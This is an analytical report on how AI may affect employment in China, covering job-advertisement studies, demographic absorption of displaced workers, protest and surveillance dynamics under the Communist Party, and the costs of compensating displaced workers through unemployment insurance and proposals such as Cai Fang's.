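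A much larger study, *The Pulse Beneath the Job Title* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, August 2026), used 752.6 million advertisements carried by five recruitment platforms between January 2022 and June 2026. It also found that the most exposed occupations made up a shrinking share of advertisements. Exposed tasks were declining more slowly. The slope relating exposure to decline was -1.33 for occupations and -0.83 for broad groups of tasks. A task can outlast an occupation because it appears in many kinds of job. For example, shop managers also do some bookkeeping, so employers still ask for bookkeeping when they advertise for fewer accountants.

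The average exposure of advertised work fell only slightly, by about 0.013. By comparison, the exposure of a production worker's job ranges from about 0.17 in the lowest wage band to 0.48 in the highest, where more of the work is documentation and coordination. Chen and colleagues call their results descriptive and say an economic slowdown could explain them as well as technology could.

Researchers at ShanghaiTech University draw a more optimistic conclusion from largely the same data. Yicai Global's *AI Restructures China's Labor Market, but Job Disappearance Is False Proposition* reports their finding that more than a quarter of positions newly advertised since ChatGPT's release have been highly exposed to AI, but also that about 21 million jobs came from the reorganisation of tasks. The researchers put the 21 million at 18.6% of all recruitment positions, which implies a total of about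 113 million. Urban employment grew by only about 16 million in 2023, 2024 and 2025 together, by TrendForce's figures, so the 21 million must be advertised positions, many of which replaced existing jobs, rather than additional jobs.

None of these studies counts dismissals, which may not account for most of automation's effect on jobs. In an interview at the Summer Davos forum in June 2026, Zhang Dandan told Caixin that companies were mostly responding to AI by freezing or reducing outside recruitment, while total employment stayed stable (Caixin, *AI Is Freezing Entry-Level Hiring More Than Cutting Jobs*, 2026). A company that replaces clerks this way avoids dismissals and the disputes they can cause.

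### How much of the decline is due to AI?

Youth unemployment reached its record high in mid-2023, about half a year after ChatGPT's release, when Chinese regulators were still finishing the rules for public chatbots. Few Chinese companies could have replaced many workers with language models by then. The high level of youth unemployment must have other causes, though AI may have added to it since.

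The property slump is the most obvious pressure on jobs. In December 2025 second-hand home prices fell in all 70 large and medium-sized cities that the statistics bureau tracks, and construction output shrank by 1.1% over the year. The World Bank's *Rebalancing Growth* (2026) expects economic growth to slow to 4.4% in 2026 as property continues to adjust and consumers remain cautious. Growing industries don't fully make up for this. High-tech companies create fewer jobs for the same output than property or services do, according to Zhang Xiaochong's Beijing News article *10月失业率降到5.1%，就业大局稳住了* (2026).

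China's property slump may help explain the decline in occupations exposed to AI, because when flats stop selling, developers need fewer accountants, mortgage brokers and advertising copywriters as well as fewer bricklayers. The government's earlier crackdowns on technology companies and private tutoring also reduced demand for programmers and editors. Recruitment can therefore fall in an occupation with a high exposure score without AI being the cause.

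PwC's *2026 Global AI Jobs Barometer* (2026) reports that employers posted 47% fewer job advertisements in 2025 than in 2018 in the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, and 16% more in the least exposed quarter. AI may not explain all of this large gap, because ChatGPT did not exist for four of those years. Growth in advertisements has also slowed since 2022 in all four groups of occupations, including the least exposed.

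British researchers ran into a similar problem in *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025). They found that advertisements for exposed jobs had fallen relative to others since ChatGPT's release, but that the relationship was already changing before then. Most exposed jobs could also be done from home, so the spread of remote work could have produced the same pattern. Depending on which model rated the jobs, a study with a single rater could have found a clear association or none. The Peking University scores also rely on ratings by a language model.

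AI has probably reduced hiring in a few fields. Zhaopin's vice president, Li Qiang, said in Caixin's *AI Drives a Two-Way Shift in China's Labor Market, Survey Shows* (2026) that openings in editing and customer service had fallen since ChatGPT's release, while AI-related hiring had surged. This would be expected if companies were using language models for the tasks the models do best. A better test would compare companies that adopted AI with similar companies in the same city and industry that did not. Until someone does this on a large scale, any national total for jobs lost to AI is a guess.

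### The case from demography

China's rapid ageing is the best reason to think the country could absorb a good deal of automation. The number of people aged 16 to 59 was 851 million in 2025, down 0.8% in a year, according to RANE's *China Plans to Stabilize Employment in an Age of Change* (2026). That is a loss of about 7 million people. Gulf Times' *China pins hopes on society-wide AI push to add jobs* reported that some 300 million people are due to retire over the next decade. If a company's older clerks retire and it can't find enough young ones to replace them, it can install AI without displacing anyone.

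Fewer young people will replace the retirees. China has 230 million children under 16, an average of about 14 million for each year of age, and only 7.92 million babies were born in 2025. The number of workers is already falling. It was 725 million at the end of 2025, down from the roughly 734 million that Chen and colleagues give using the previous official figures.

Leaders who worry about pensions and growth have good reason to welcome automation in these circumstances. *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism* (Fu, 2025) reports that Ji Mo, chief China economist at DBS Bank, has argued that AI's contribution to the economy can partly offset the effects of ageing. The argument depends on how fast AI removes jobs, because people retire at a fairly steady pace.

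### How much displacement could retirements absorb?

Retirements give a rough estimate of the limit. The 300 million retirements over ten years average 30 million a year. Cities and towns have 65.6% of China's jobs, and if they have the same share of retirements, about 19.7 million urban workers retire each year.

New workers will need some of the jobs that retirees leave. China had 12.7 million graduates in 2026, and its number of migrant workers rose by about 1.5 million in 2025. If that number rises by as much again, at least 14.2 million people will be looking for urban work for the first time. If employers refilled every retiree's job, about 5.5 million jobs would be left after these new workers were hired, and AI could do those jobs without leaving anyone out of work.

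| Share of urban jobs AI removes each year | Jobs removed | Balance after retirements and new workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 2.4 million | 3.1 million jobs to spare |
| 1% | 4.8 million | 0.7 million jobs to spare |
| 3% | 14.3 million | 8.8 million jobs too few |

Retirements can absorb job losses of up to about 1.2% a year (5.5 million divided by 475 million). The fall in the working-age population, which accounts for both people reaching 60 and people turning 16, gives a similar limit. If 65.6% of the yearly fall of 7 million is in cities, they lose about 4.5 million potential workers a year, and the limit is just under 1%.

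Both estimates are probably too generous. Some of the 300 million have already stopped working, many young people enter work without a degree, and later retirement would leave fewer jobs to refill. The 2025 record is a bigger problem for the calculation, because urban employment grew by 1.90 million but unemployment did not fall noticeably. The cities seem to have gained more workers than they lost, as people were still moving in from the countryside and some villages probably became part of towns. As long as that continues, cities need extra jobs just to keep unemployment steady, and the limit could be well below 1%. IZA World of Labor's *The Chinese labor market, 2000–2024* predicts that rural migrants will help fill future shortages of workers, but many have returned home in recent years because of barriers to settling permanently in the cities.

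New jobs would raise the limit. If AI created 2 million additional urban jobs a year, for instance, the cities could lose another 0.4% of their existing jobs without a rise in unemployment. The human resources minister, Wang Xiaoping, has said that China is working to use AI to create jobs. But Cai Fang, one of the country's best-known labour economists, wrote in a recent book that "job destruction often precedes and outweighs job creation". Yuen Yuen Ang, a political economist at Johns Hopkins University, doubts that China's new industries can grow fast enough to replace the old ones soon.

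If AI removed 1% of urban jobs a year, that would be about 4.8 million jobs. The government already plans to help 25 million unemployed people back into work between 2026 and 2030, or 5 million a year, according to 24 Chasa's *Безработицата в китайските градове спадна до 5,1% през октомври* (2026). Officials would have to help roughly twice as many people, though retirements would make it easier to find openings.

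About 500 million people in China's cities have a job or are looking for one. At 3%, the annual shortfall of 8.8 million jobs would raise urban unemployment from 5.2% to about 7% in the first year and to more than 10% by the third, unless people took gig work or stopped looking. The government's target for 2026 is around 5.5%. China's nearest precedent for job losses on this scale is the layoffs at state enterprises in the late 1990s.

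Whether 3% is plausible depends on how much work AI can do and how quickly companies adopt it. Suppose that a quarter of all urban jobs are highly exposed, the share that the ShanghaiTech researchers found among new job advertisements, and that AI eventually removes every one of them. The loss would be 1% of urban jobs a year if this took 25 years, and 3% if it took a little over eight. Today's models would not remove every exposed job, because many include tasks that still need a person. AGI would put many more jobs at risk. The leadership could therefore tolerate very capable AI that spreads slowly, or weaker AI that spreads fast, more easily than AGI that companies adopt within a few years.

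### Why graduates are a special problem

The calculation assumes that any worker could fill any job, but language models are best at the office work that graduates want. *How Will Artificial Intelligence Affect Our Work?* (Zhang Dandan, 2025) lists accountants, auditors, editors and programmers among the most exposed occupations, and cleaners, porters, cooks and dishwashers among the least exposed. As China ages, it will need more people to look after the old and to replace the many factory workers who retire.

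A city could then have too few workers and too few jobs at the same time. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 people retire in a year, 30 from offices and 70 from factories, kitchens and care homes. AI removes ten of the vacant office jobs, which leaves 90 vacancies. Ninety young people start looking for work, but 60 of them have degrees and want the 20 remaining office jobs. Forty graduates would not get an office job, and 40 of the 70 other jobs would stay vacant because only 30 people want them.

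The graduates could take those jobs, and some do. But a family that has paid for four years of university may not accept an assembly-line job for their child, and an accounting graduate would need training to work as a nurse. The labour ministry's new training programmes include nursing skills for migrant workers and courses for the electric-vehicle industry, which suggests officials expect demand in those fields. The programmes also cover AI, but the rewards in that field go to a small group. Computer-science graduates from elite universities can earn up to 600,000 yuan a year at internet companies, while most graduates send out dozens of applications and go to 20 or 30 interviews to get a handful of offers, according to Caixin's *China's AI Hiring Boom Belies a Struggling Job Market* (2026).

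The entry-level jobs that remain may also become harder to get. Chen and colleagues found that basic bookkeeping made up 68% of the tasks in the lowest-paid accounting jobs and 49% in the highest-paid. Employers hiring for the highest-paid jobs more often wanted compliance work, data analysis and an intermediate certificate. If software takes over the bookkeeping, new graduates lose the jobs in which they would have learned these other skills. In *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire*, Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment argues that the more acute short-term risk comes from students who did well at school and took prestigious science or engineering degrees, because their job losses would be a new threat to economic and social stability.

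Automation could eventually remove factory and service jobs too. China produced 773,000 industrial robots in 2025, 28% more than the year before, and it installs more factory robots each year than all other countries combined. For now, low wages slow automation. One clothing manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that he had left his automated line idle because it cost too much to start up and his experienced workers made better clothes. If robots become cheaper, they could first fill the factory vacancies created by demographic change, then replace people who still want those jobs. They could also take over some of the driving and delivery work that people now turn to when they lose other jobs. Baidu's launch of robotaxis in Wuhan has already worried taxi drivers there.

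## Would large job losses threaten Communist Party rule?

Large job losses would probably bring many more protests in China, but past evidence suggests that most would stay local and that the Party could contain them. State enterprises laid off about 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, and no national movement formed. That record is less reassuring now, because the economy creates fewer new jobs and AI could reduce hiring in every large city at once.

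### From a lost job to pressure on officials

The argument that job losses endanger the Party starts from performance legitimacy, the idea that people accept a government because it delivers prosperity and order, not because they elected it. Scanlon (2026), in *The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions*, describes this as an unspoken bargain in which the public tolerates one-party government as long as life keeps getting better. Because this bargain was never negotiated, nobody knows how much hardship would break it. The argument also depends on a series of events, any of which might not happen.

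In the earlier example, a company with 1,000 clerks has a new AI model that can handle half the calls. If the manager dismisses 500 clerks, they lose their pay at once, and they also lose status if the only work they can find is driving for an app. If the manager stops hiring instead, nobody at the company has lost anything to protest about.

The dismissed clerks would then have to see their loss as a shared injustice. They might, since they had the same employer and lost their jobs on the same day. But some may blame themselves for not learning to use AI, and others may take a settlement and leave.

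To act together, the clerks have to find each other, agree on a demand and decide that it is worth the risk. The Chinese state works hard to stop people at this stage, as part of its efforts to prevent and contain unrest, which it calls stability maintenance, or *weiwen*. The Diplomat's *Grassroots Protests Are Frequent in Xi Jinping’s China* (2022) describes pervasive surveillance, "grid" policing that divides neighbourhoods into small blocks, and a "targeted population" system for people the authorities consider prone to activism.

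Finally, the protest has to put pressure on officials who can do something about it. Kevin Slaten leads research on Chinese protests at Freedom House, an American pro-democracy organisation. He said in 聯合新聞網's *調查：大陸今年第三季抗議事件增長近三成 1/3遭打壓*, a Taiwanese news report from 2024, that people with unpaid wages or unfinished flats first confront the company. He said they gradually turn to the government, either because they want it to step in or because they blame it for poor regulation.

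Local officials respond to complaints. Scanlon cites field experiments in which Chinese local governments answered 36% of queries, compared with 22% in the United States. Answering takes little effort, so this shows only that officials pay attention. Chen, Pan and Xu (2016), in *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, came closer to testing why officials respond. They sent county governments online requests for help with economic hardship, and counties were more likely to reply when the writer threatened collective action.

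Protests that worry a county official are still far from threatening Party rule. To do that, protests in different cities would have to join up and turn on the national leadership, and part of the elite or the police would probably have to waver. Protesters seldom attack the national leadership openly. In Tibetan Review's *Far more protests taking place in China than reported* (2026), Slaten explains that people are careful in public not to link their complaints to the central government, but that this doesn't mean they trust it.

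### The layoffs of 1998–2001

The state-enterprise layoffs are the best test of the argument, because the losses were very large and the state caused them. By the mid-1990s many state companies, especially in steel and textiles, were losing money to new competitors. In 1997 the government decided to consolidate the strategic ones and let the rest restructure, merge or collapse. According to an essay in the magazine Asterisk, 7 to 9 million workers lost their jobs in nearly every year from 1998 to 2000. China then had fewer than half of today's 475 million urban workers, so the losses came to about 3% of urban jobs a year or more, a rate that retirements could not absorb today.

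The northeast suffered most. Tiexi, a district of the city of Shenyang, had 300,000 industrial workers, and half of them lost their jobs. Besides their wages, they lost benefits from their *danwei*, or work unit, which had provided housing, medical care, a pension and childcare. They also lost status, because the state had told them for decades that workers were the masters of the nation, and they knew that the state had decided on the layoffs.

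Many of them did protest. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee found in *Against the Law* (2007) that workers in the northeast usually organised factory by factory and directed their anger at managers and local officials. In March 2002 workers from several factories in Liaoyang, another northeastern city, marched together, which came closer to the kind of movement the Party fears. The authorities arrested the organisers, and a court sentenced one, Yao Fuxin, to seven years in prison.

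Fast growth is a common explanation for why the protests didn't spread, but most of the laid-off workers were less likely to get the new jobs. While the northeast declined, Hong Kong investors built more than 65,000 factories in the Pearl River Delta in the south. The factories employed about six million people, and the delta's economy grew almost eightfold between 1991 and 2001. But most of the laid-off workers were in their forties and fifties, and the new employers preferred graduates or young migrants from the countryside. China joined the World Trade Organization (WTO) in December 2001, after the worst of the layoffs, so the export boom that followed cannot explain the absence of a national movement in 1999.

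Growth may have helped prevent unrest mainly by dividing people. An essay in Asterisk argues that because some people were getting rich so quickly, those left behind came to believe that only lazy or useless workers had lost their jobs. Villagers in Liaoning told the anthropologist Xiang Biao that they looked down on neighbours who had failed to find work abroad. The state encouraged this view by talking less about the collective and more about self-improvement. If the essay is right, job losses often didn't lead to unrest that police had to suppress, because people didn't see their loss as a shared injustice. But the essay relies on fieldwork and personal accounts, and nobody measured how many workers blamed themselves.

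Through the layoffs, the leadership imposed years of misery on a region of about 100 million people because it thought keeping loss-making factories open would be worse. Leaders who thought the same about falling behind in AI might accept heavy job losses again.

### The tutoring closures of 2021

In July 2021 the central government banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects to reduce pupils' workload and the cost of raising a family. The founder of New Oriental, one of the largest tutoring companies, said in January 2022 that it had dismissed 60,000 people. Many tutors were young graduates, like the people whose office jobs AI now threatens. Tutors angry about losing their jobs could also easily blame the central government, which had imposed the ban.

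The tutors did not form a national movement either. The economy was growing fast, many parents resented tutoring fees, and the tutors had worked for thousands of separate companies. It is hard to say how much local protest there was, because Freedom House only began counting protests in June 2022.

The tutoring closures hit one industry, so a former tutor could look for a job in marketing or administration. AI could reduce hiring in accounting, editing, customer service and programming at the same time, which would leave a dismissed accountant with fewer other jobs to apply for. The tutoring case is therefore good evidence that the leadership will sacrifice graduate jobs for another goal when growth is strong, but weaker evidence that graduates would stay quiet if AI took office jobs across the economy.

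### Do the same conditions hold now?

Economic conditions are less favourable now than in either case, because growth and job creation have slowed. There is also no obvious equivalent of WTO entry. Exports already drive much of China's growth, and analysts in The Straits Times' *With national holidays approaching, workers in China demand a proper break* say this export-driven growth depends on companies competing to cut costs, which holds down wages and limits job opportunities.

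The government also can't count on a remedy it used for earlier layoffs. In 1999 it began expanding higher education, partly to keep young people out of the labour market and leave jobs for laid-off workers. University attendance rose by 600% in less than ten years. Sending more people to university would do little now, because graduates are already the ones who can't find work.

Migrants who lose their jobs may also find it harder to go home. *中國社會抗爭暴增5成 「零工經濟」這類抗議最常見* (鍾, 2026) reports an assessment by Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council, the ministry that handles relations with Beijing. The council concludes that migrants who lose city jobs can no longer fall back on their villages, because local governments have taken much of the migrants' land or the migrants have transferred the right to farm it. The council is not a neutral observer, and its claim does not include a figure for how many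 migrants still have land.

People's tendency to blame themselves may have survived better. Xiang Biao describes a "last bus" mentality, the fear that anyone who misses the latest opportunity will be left behind for good. In 2023 more than 250,000 people in China paid for basic courses on AI. A clerk who thinks she lost her job because she learned to use AI too late does not blame the Party. But people blamed themselves more readily when they could see others getting rich. Mingwei Liu, who studies employment at Rutgers University, says the implicit contract between effort and reward is breaking down, since companies still demand long hours but offer less in return. If hard-working people with the right skills also fail to find jobs, fewer of them will blame themselves.

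### What the protest counts show

The main public count of Chinese protests is Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2026). Its researchers use some software to help them search news reports, Chinese social media and information from civil-society groups. They focus on people acting together in public places. The US government initially funded the project, which now relies on private money.

Freedom House logged 5,343 events in 2025, 44% more than in 2024. Labour protests rose by 58%. Migrant workers try to collect their pay before going home for the Lunar New Year, and in the four months before the 2026 holiday there were 60% more labour protests than in the same period a year earlier. Freedom House links the increase to the property slump, weak consumption and companies that cannot pay their workers, not to AI.

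Freedom House's count of protests fell in 2026, to 846 in the second quarter, 45% fewer than a year earlier. 聯合新聞網's *自由之家：中國第3季爆發近千起抗議事件* (2026) gives 948 for the third quarter, down from 1,392 a year earlier. But in February 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China ordered platforms to remove or hide content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that posts about protests on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If the campaign also hid half of the protests that researchers would otherwise have found, the second-quarter count would have been about 1,700 without it, slightly more than the 1,540 or so counted a year earlier. Nobody knows how many protests the campaign hid, so the 2026 figures can't show whether protest is growing or shrinking.

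Even the 2025 figure is far too low as a total. Freedom House estimates that China has about 100,000 collective protests a year, which would mean that Freedom House records roughly one in twenty. It also counts each protest as one event, whether it involves a few dozen workers at a factory gate or thousands of people in a city centre. Researchers inside China are less free to collect the missing data. Police in Guangzhou detained the editor of a labour news outlet in September 2026 after his team published a 200-page review of labour rights, according to the advocacy group Human Rights in China (HRIC).

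China can evidently have many protests without the Party losing control. Most are about money, and many workers never protest because they can take their complaint to an official body. In 2024, workers filed 665,000 pay disputes with local labour offices, while Freedom House logged 3,704 protests of all kinds. Courts accepted 648,000 labour disputes in the first nine months of 2025, 37.5% more than a year earlier. These procedures split a shared grievance into thousands of separate claims, which workers may win without ever meeting each other.

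The authorities increasingly use force or detention when workers protest. Freedom House found some form of repression in at least 25% of labour protests in 2024 and 2025, up from 13% in 2023. But protesters have also won some concessions from private companies and local officials, The Washington Times (2022) reported.

### Graduates, drivers and factory workers

Drivers and delivery riders would probably be the quickest to organise against AI. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council puts the number of riders at more than 14 million. They use the same streets and apps, and have the same complaints about algorithms, security guards and traffic police. Riders in several places held protests in late December 2025. Drivers can also see the robotaxis that take their passengers. But cities can limit the number of robotaxis, and platforms can raise the fees they pay, so local officials may be able to settle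 these disputes without involving Beijing.

Factory workers also find it easy to gather, since they leave by the same gate. Workers of all kinds led 54% of the protests that Freedom House logged in the last quarter of 2025. Unpaid wages give workers a clear demand, which officials can meet by pressing the owner to pay. If a factory replaces its workers with robots but pays them everything it owes, they have less to demand. The danger to the authorities would be greater if many factories in one city did this in the same year, because the dismissed workers could not move to another factory nearby.

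Graduates are harder to bring together. Many are never hired, so they have no colleagues and no employer to confront. Some respond by "lying flat", a Chinese expression for no longer competing for money and status. Even this worries the Party, and in 2026 the Ministry of State Security ran a campaign that accused "foreign forces" of paying people to spread the idea, according to IANS's *Chinese Communist Party intensifying censorship efforts*.

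But graduates can organise online. In September 2026 a car-lighting company fired 107 newly hired graduates, and the online outcry led Volkswagen and other customers to investigate. Another campaign used a small app on WeChat, China's main messaging service, to rate businesses by whether they gave staff a full weekend off. It attracted 150,000 contributors in about two months before the authorities suspended it. Middle-class people also protest in person when their savings are at stake. Homeowners led 36% of the protests that Freedom House logged in the second quarter of 2026, more than any other group.

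Graduates' anger would also be harder for local officials to settle. A mayor can make one company pay its workers, but cannot create thousands of office jobs. The graduates would live in every large city, and their parents, who had paid for years of education, would share their disappointment. As Singer points out, a student who chooses a field at 18 could find it transformed by the time she graduates at 22. If graduates blamed the AI Plus programme, they would have a common target in Beijing. Young people had one in November 2022, when they held up blank sheets of paper in several cities to protest against pandemic controls.

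Drivers and factory workers are therefore more likely to protest, but a graduate protest would be more likely to spread and turn political. This is a judgement about a rare event. The tutors also had a common target, but they did not start a national movement.

### AI as a tool against unrest

AI could also make protests easier to suppress, which would weaken the argument that it endangers the Party. The best evidence comes from *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023), which examined whether Chinese police bought more facial recognition after unrest in their prefecture, an area usually centred on one large city. The researchers compared 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of world news, with about three million government purchasing contracts from 2013 to 2019. The episodes included public demands and threats as well as protests.

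When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, a common measure of spread, police purchases rose by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Based on the study's averages, about 18 more episodes of unrest in a quarter would go with roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with a typical total of 1.7. An increase of 18 was exceptional, since the average prefecture had only 2.4 episodes a quarter.

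Cities with more unrest may already have been buying more technology for other reasons, such as faster growth, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to isolate the effect of unrest. Thunder and rain affect whether people protest but have no obvious influence on whether police buy software. Unrest they could attribute to weather had an even larger effect on purchases, about 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. Purchases also rose mostly after unrest and only slightly before it, which suggests that police were reacting to events.

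The researchers used the weather again to test whether facial recognition reduced unrest. Weather that usually increased unrest had less effect in prefectures whose police had already bought more of the technology. AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, did not weaken the weather's effect. Police forces with more AI later hired fewer officers and shifted towards skilled desk jobs.

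Government spending on repression also helped the companies that supplied the police. A company that won its first police contract after a period of high unrest was producing about 49% more software two years later, including products for shops and other private customers. Such companies became three times as likely to start exporting. Beraja and colleagues conclude that AI and autocratic rule can strengthen each other, though they warn against inferring that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

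The study's data end before ChatGPT and cover a period of much faster growth, so they don't show that facial recognition could contain protests after mass layoffs. The study also measures unrest, not discontent. A dismissed clerk may stay at home because of the cameras, but she will still have no income. Newer systems may help the authorities stop people earlier, while they are still talking to each other. In late 2026 police in China questioned at least three members of a WeChat group, or their parents, about a vigil in Melbourne for a dead delivery rider, HRIC (2026) reported. The members did not know whether software or a person had alerted the police.

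Surveillance has not prevented sudden protests, however. Freedom House has recorded at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to an individual brought hundreds of people onto the streets. In August 2025, hundreds protested in Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, over the bullying of a teenage girl. After police cracked down, thousands came out that evening, and some chanted "give us back democracy". In Chongqing in June 2026, police detained people at a protest about the killing of cats and dogs, but more residents joined, and the authorities took four days to end it. None of these protests was about AI, but the suicide of a laid-off worker could provoke a similar reaction. Facial recognition can help police find the participants afterwards, but it is much less useful for predicting which death or video will make people angry.

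### Would better surveillance make leaders bolder?

Leaders who are confident they can contain protests should be willing to accept more job losses. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they will tolerate 100 large protests a year and expect ten for every million jobs lost. They could then accept the loss of 10 million jobs, or almost 17 million if surveillance prevented four in every ten protests. AI would also reduce their dependence on street police, who may sympathise with protesters or be owed wages themselves. Taiwan's Mainland Affairs Council claims that many governments at county level and below owe wages to their staff, including police.

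But the calculation assumes that each protest is independent. If news of one protest starts others, as the first arrests did in Chongqing, protests can increase much faster than job losses. Surveillance also doesn't restore the incomes and consumer spending that performance legitimacy depends on. Beijing's behaviour suggests that it doesn't feel safe enough to ignore discontent. Even with all these tools, officials held back Baidu's robotaxis for several months in 2024 after taxi drivers in Wuhan complained, and in 2026 they decided to censor "negative feelings".

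Suppressing protest can also leave the leadership badly informed. Beraja and colleagues mention an argument by the political scientist Peter Lorentzen that news reports of local unrest help Beijing learn what local officials are hiding. A mayor whose career depends on both AI adoption and public order has little reason to report that the two conflict. If police and censors hide the first protests over AI, the leadership may not learn how many people have lost work until the number is large. Better surveillance therefore probably makes leaders more willing to accept slow, scattered job losses, but it gives them less protection if office hiring collapses across the country within a year or two.

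## Could the state compensate the people who lose their jobs?

The Chinese state could afford to support most workers who lose insured jobs to AI, at least for a year or so. It is much less prepared to help gig workers and graduates who never find a first job. Unemployment insurance covers only about half of urban workers, and Xi has rejected the kind of unconditional support that would reach the rest.

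Compensation would reduce the political risk of automation, so leaders who could share the gains could let companies automate much faster. If the state taxed part of what a company saves by dismissing 500 clerks and used the money to support them, the clerks would have less reason to protest and could keep spending. If the company's owners keep the whole saving, the Party loses some of the support it gets from rising incomes with each lost job.

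### Who the safety net covers

At the end of 2025, 249 million people had unemployment insurance, according to the National Bureau of Statistics' *中华人民共和国2025年国民经济和社会发展统计公报*. That is equivalent to 52% of urban workers. Under China's Social Insurance Law, people can claim only if they have contributed for at least a year and lost their job involuntarily. Benefits run out after 12 to 24 months, depending on how long the person contributed. This means a dismissed clerk can usually claim, but not a graduate the company would have hired if it hadn't bought AI software.

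If about 5 million people were claiming unemployment insurance at any one time in 2025, a little over twice as many as in 2019, they made up roughly a fifth of the 26 million or so unemployed people in the cities. Caixin's *China’s Unemployment Insurance Fund Posts Deficit as Benefit Payments Jump* (2026) reports that the fund paid out 161.6 billion yuan in basic benefits in 2025, 34.2% more than in 2024, and ran a deficit of 9.13 billion yuan.

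The fund ran a deficit largely because the government chose to cut the contribution rate to help employers. The cut saved them 187.2 billion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's *稳就业促增收，2026年将这样发力* (2026). If employers had paid that money, the fund would have had a surplus of about 178 billion yuan, enough to double the benefits. But higher contributions would have made workers more expensive to employ when companies were already reluctant to hire.

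Migrants and gig workers are the least protected if they lose their work. China's household registration system, or *hukou*, ties many public services to the place where a person is registered, which for a migrant is usually a village far from work. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese make sense of the AI future* points out that gig workers, the self-employed and rural residents miss out on many welfare benefits. A driver who loses his fares to robotaxis may have no employer who paid into the insurance fund for him, and he may be unable to show that he was dismissed.

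Almost everyone belongs to a pension scheme. About 547 million people are in the one for urban employees, and 529 million are in one for other residents that pays far less. A clerk who loses her job to AI at 45 and turns to gig work may stop building up the better pension, so she could still be poorer as a result 20 years later.

The last resort is the minimum living allowance, a means-tested payment for poor households. In 2025 it went to 5.95 million people in cities and 33.4 million in the countryside. A laid-off office worker with savings, a flat or a working spouse would probably not qualify.

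### Who would pay

Local governments pay for most public services, and they have lost much of their income. They sell property developers long leases on urban land, which brought in about 8.7 trillion yuan in 2021 but less than 5 trillion in 2024. The supply of land for property fell by 14.4% in 2025.

Some local governments can no longer reliably pay their own staff. Stephen G. describes how they used to guarantee civil servants six months' wages a year and aim for eight, but now guarantee three and aim for six. Such a city can't promise a new benefit to laid-off accountants. The central government can borrow more easily, but its finances are under pressure too. In 2025, general public spending by central and local governments was 28.7 trillion yuan, while their revenue fell 1.7% to 21.6 trillion.

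AI could weaken these finances further, because China raises a lot of its money from wages and spending. Its largest tax is value-added tax, which companies pay on their sales and mostly pass on to consumers. Employers also typically pay 16% of a worker's wage into pension insurance, 6% into medical insurance and 5% to 12% into a housing fund. These contributions add 27 to 34 yuan to every 100 yuan a company spends on wages, but nothing to what it spends on software. Selena Guo, who studies technology and society at the advisory firm China Policy, told ChinaTalk that employers respond by outsourcing work, taking on interns and using more AI.

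Suppose the 500 dismissed clerks each earned 6,000 yuan a month. The company saves 36 million yuan a year in wages and 7.9 million in pension and medical contributions. If the AI system costs 20 million yuan a year, profit rises by about 24 million, and at the standard corporate rate of 25% the company pays 6 million more in tax. But the pension and medical funds lose 7.9 million, so the state collects less than before, even without counting the clerks' own contributions. This happens just as the clerks start claiming unemployment benefits.

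The state also loses some value-added tax when income shifts from clerks to rich shareholders. Urban residents spent about 63% of their disposable income in 2025, and rich shareholders generally spend a smaller share than clerks do. In Caixin's *Preparing for the Inevitable Shock of AI* (2026), the economist Luo Zhiheng expects AI to widen income gaps between types of worker, with large effects on consumer spending.

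Compensation is still possible. If AI makes the economy much more productive, there will be more income to tax, but the government would have to collect more of its revenue from profits. In August 2025 Wang Xingxing, the founder of the robot maker Unitree, supported giving the state a share of what robots produce. Cai Lei, a former vice-president of the online retailer JD.com, has objected that a robot tax would take resources from the companies leading adoption when China's priority is competing with other countries in technology.

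### Cai Fang's proposals

The most ambitious Chinese proposals come from Cai Fang, a former vice-president of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences with the rank of vice-minister. In February 2026 he argued that AI will soon match or surpass human intelligence and will increasingly replace human work. Scanlon reports that he wanted Beijing to spend more on social programmes, explore a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work) and subsidise "Baumol jobs".

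These jobs are named after the economist William Baumol, who observed that playing a string quartet takes as many musicians now as it did two centuries ago. Productivity in such work hardly rises, but wages have to keep up with those elsewhere, so the work becomes relatively expensive. Cai's examples include the performing arts, and he would also support businesses with "nostalgic value", such as bookshops. If AI makes factories and banks far more productive, the state could use part of the gain to pay people for work that customers still want a person to do.

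Cai was more cautious in a June front-page article for *Study Times*, the newspaper of the school that trains senior Party officials. He now used basic income as a model for a larger minimum allowance, higher minimum wages and an unconditional pension for all older people, rather than proposing a basic income itself. He wanted these changes "within appropriate limits and at a measured, gradual pace". Pekingnology's *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China* has a full translation of the article.

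Cai wants looser eligibility rules because officials can target support when they know which workers are in trouble and what would help them. As AI improves, it becomes harder to say which degree or skill will protect anyone's job, and so to decide who deserves help. Cai adds that a company profits at once from replacing a worker, while the benefits of creating a job go to society and take longer to arrive. He therefore wants the state to pay for some of those benefits in advance. Cai's *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* also treats reform of household registration as necessary, since a bigger welfare system would do little for migrants who can't claim benefits where they live.

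### What AI unemployment insurance would cost

Liu Qingfeng, who founded the AI company iFlytek and sits in the national legislature, made a narrower proposal in March 2025. He called for AI unemployment insurance with its own fund, and for a grace period of six to twelve months for layoffs. Companies that use a lot of AI would have to report how many jobs it replaces, starting with trials in the Yangtze and Pearl River deltas. Liu's company sells AI, so he has an interest in making automation more acceptable.

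The cost of basic compensation is manageable. If 5 million people shared the 161.6 billion yuan the fund paid in 2025, each claimant cost about 32,000 yuan a year, or 2,700 yuan a month, a little over half of what the average migrant worker earns. If AI removed 3% of urban jobs in a year, or 14.3 million, and everyone affected claimed for the full year, the bill at that rate would be about 460 billion yuan. That is nearly three times what the fund paid in 2025 but only 1.6% of general public spending.

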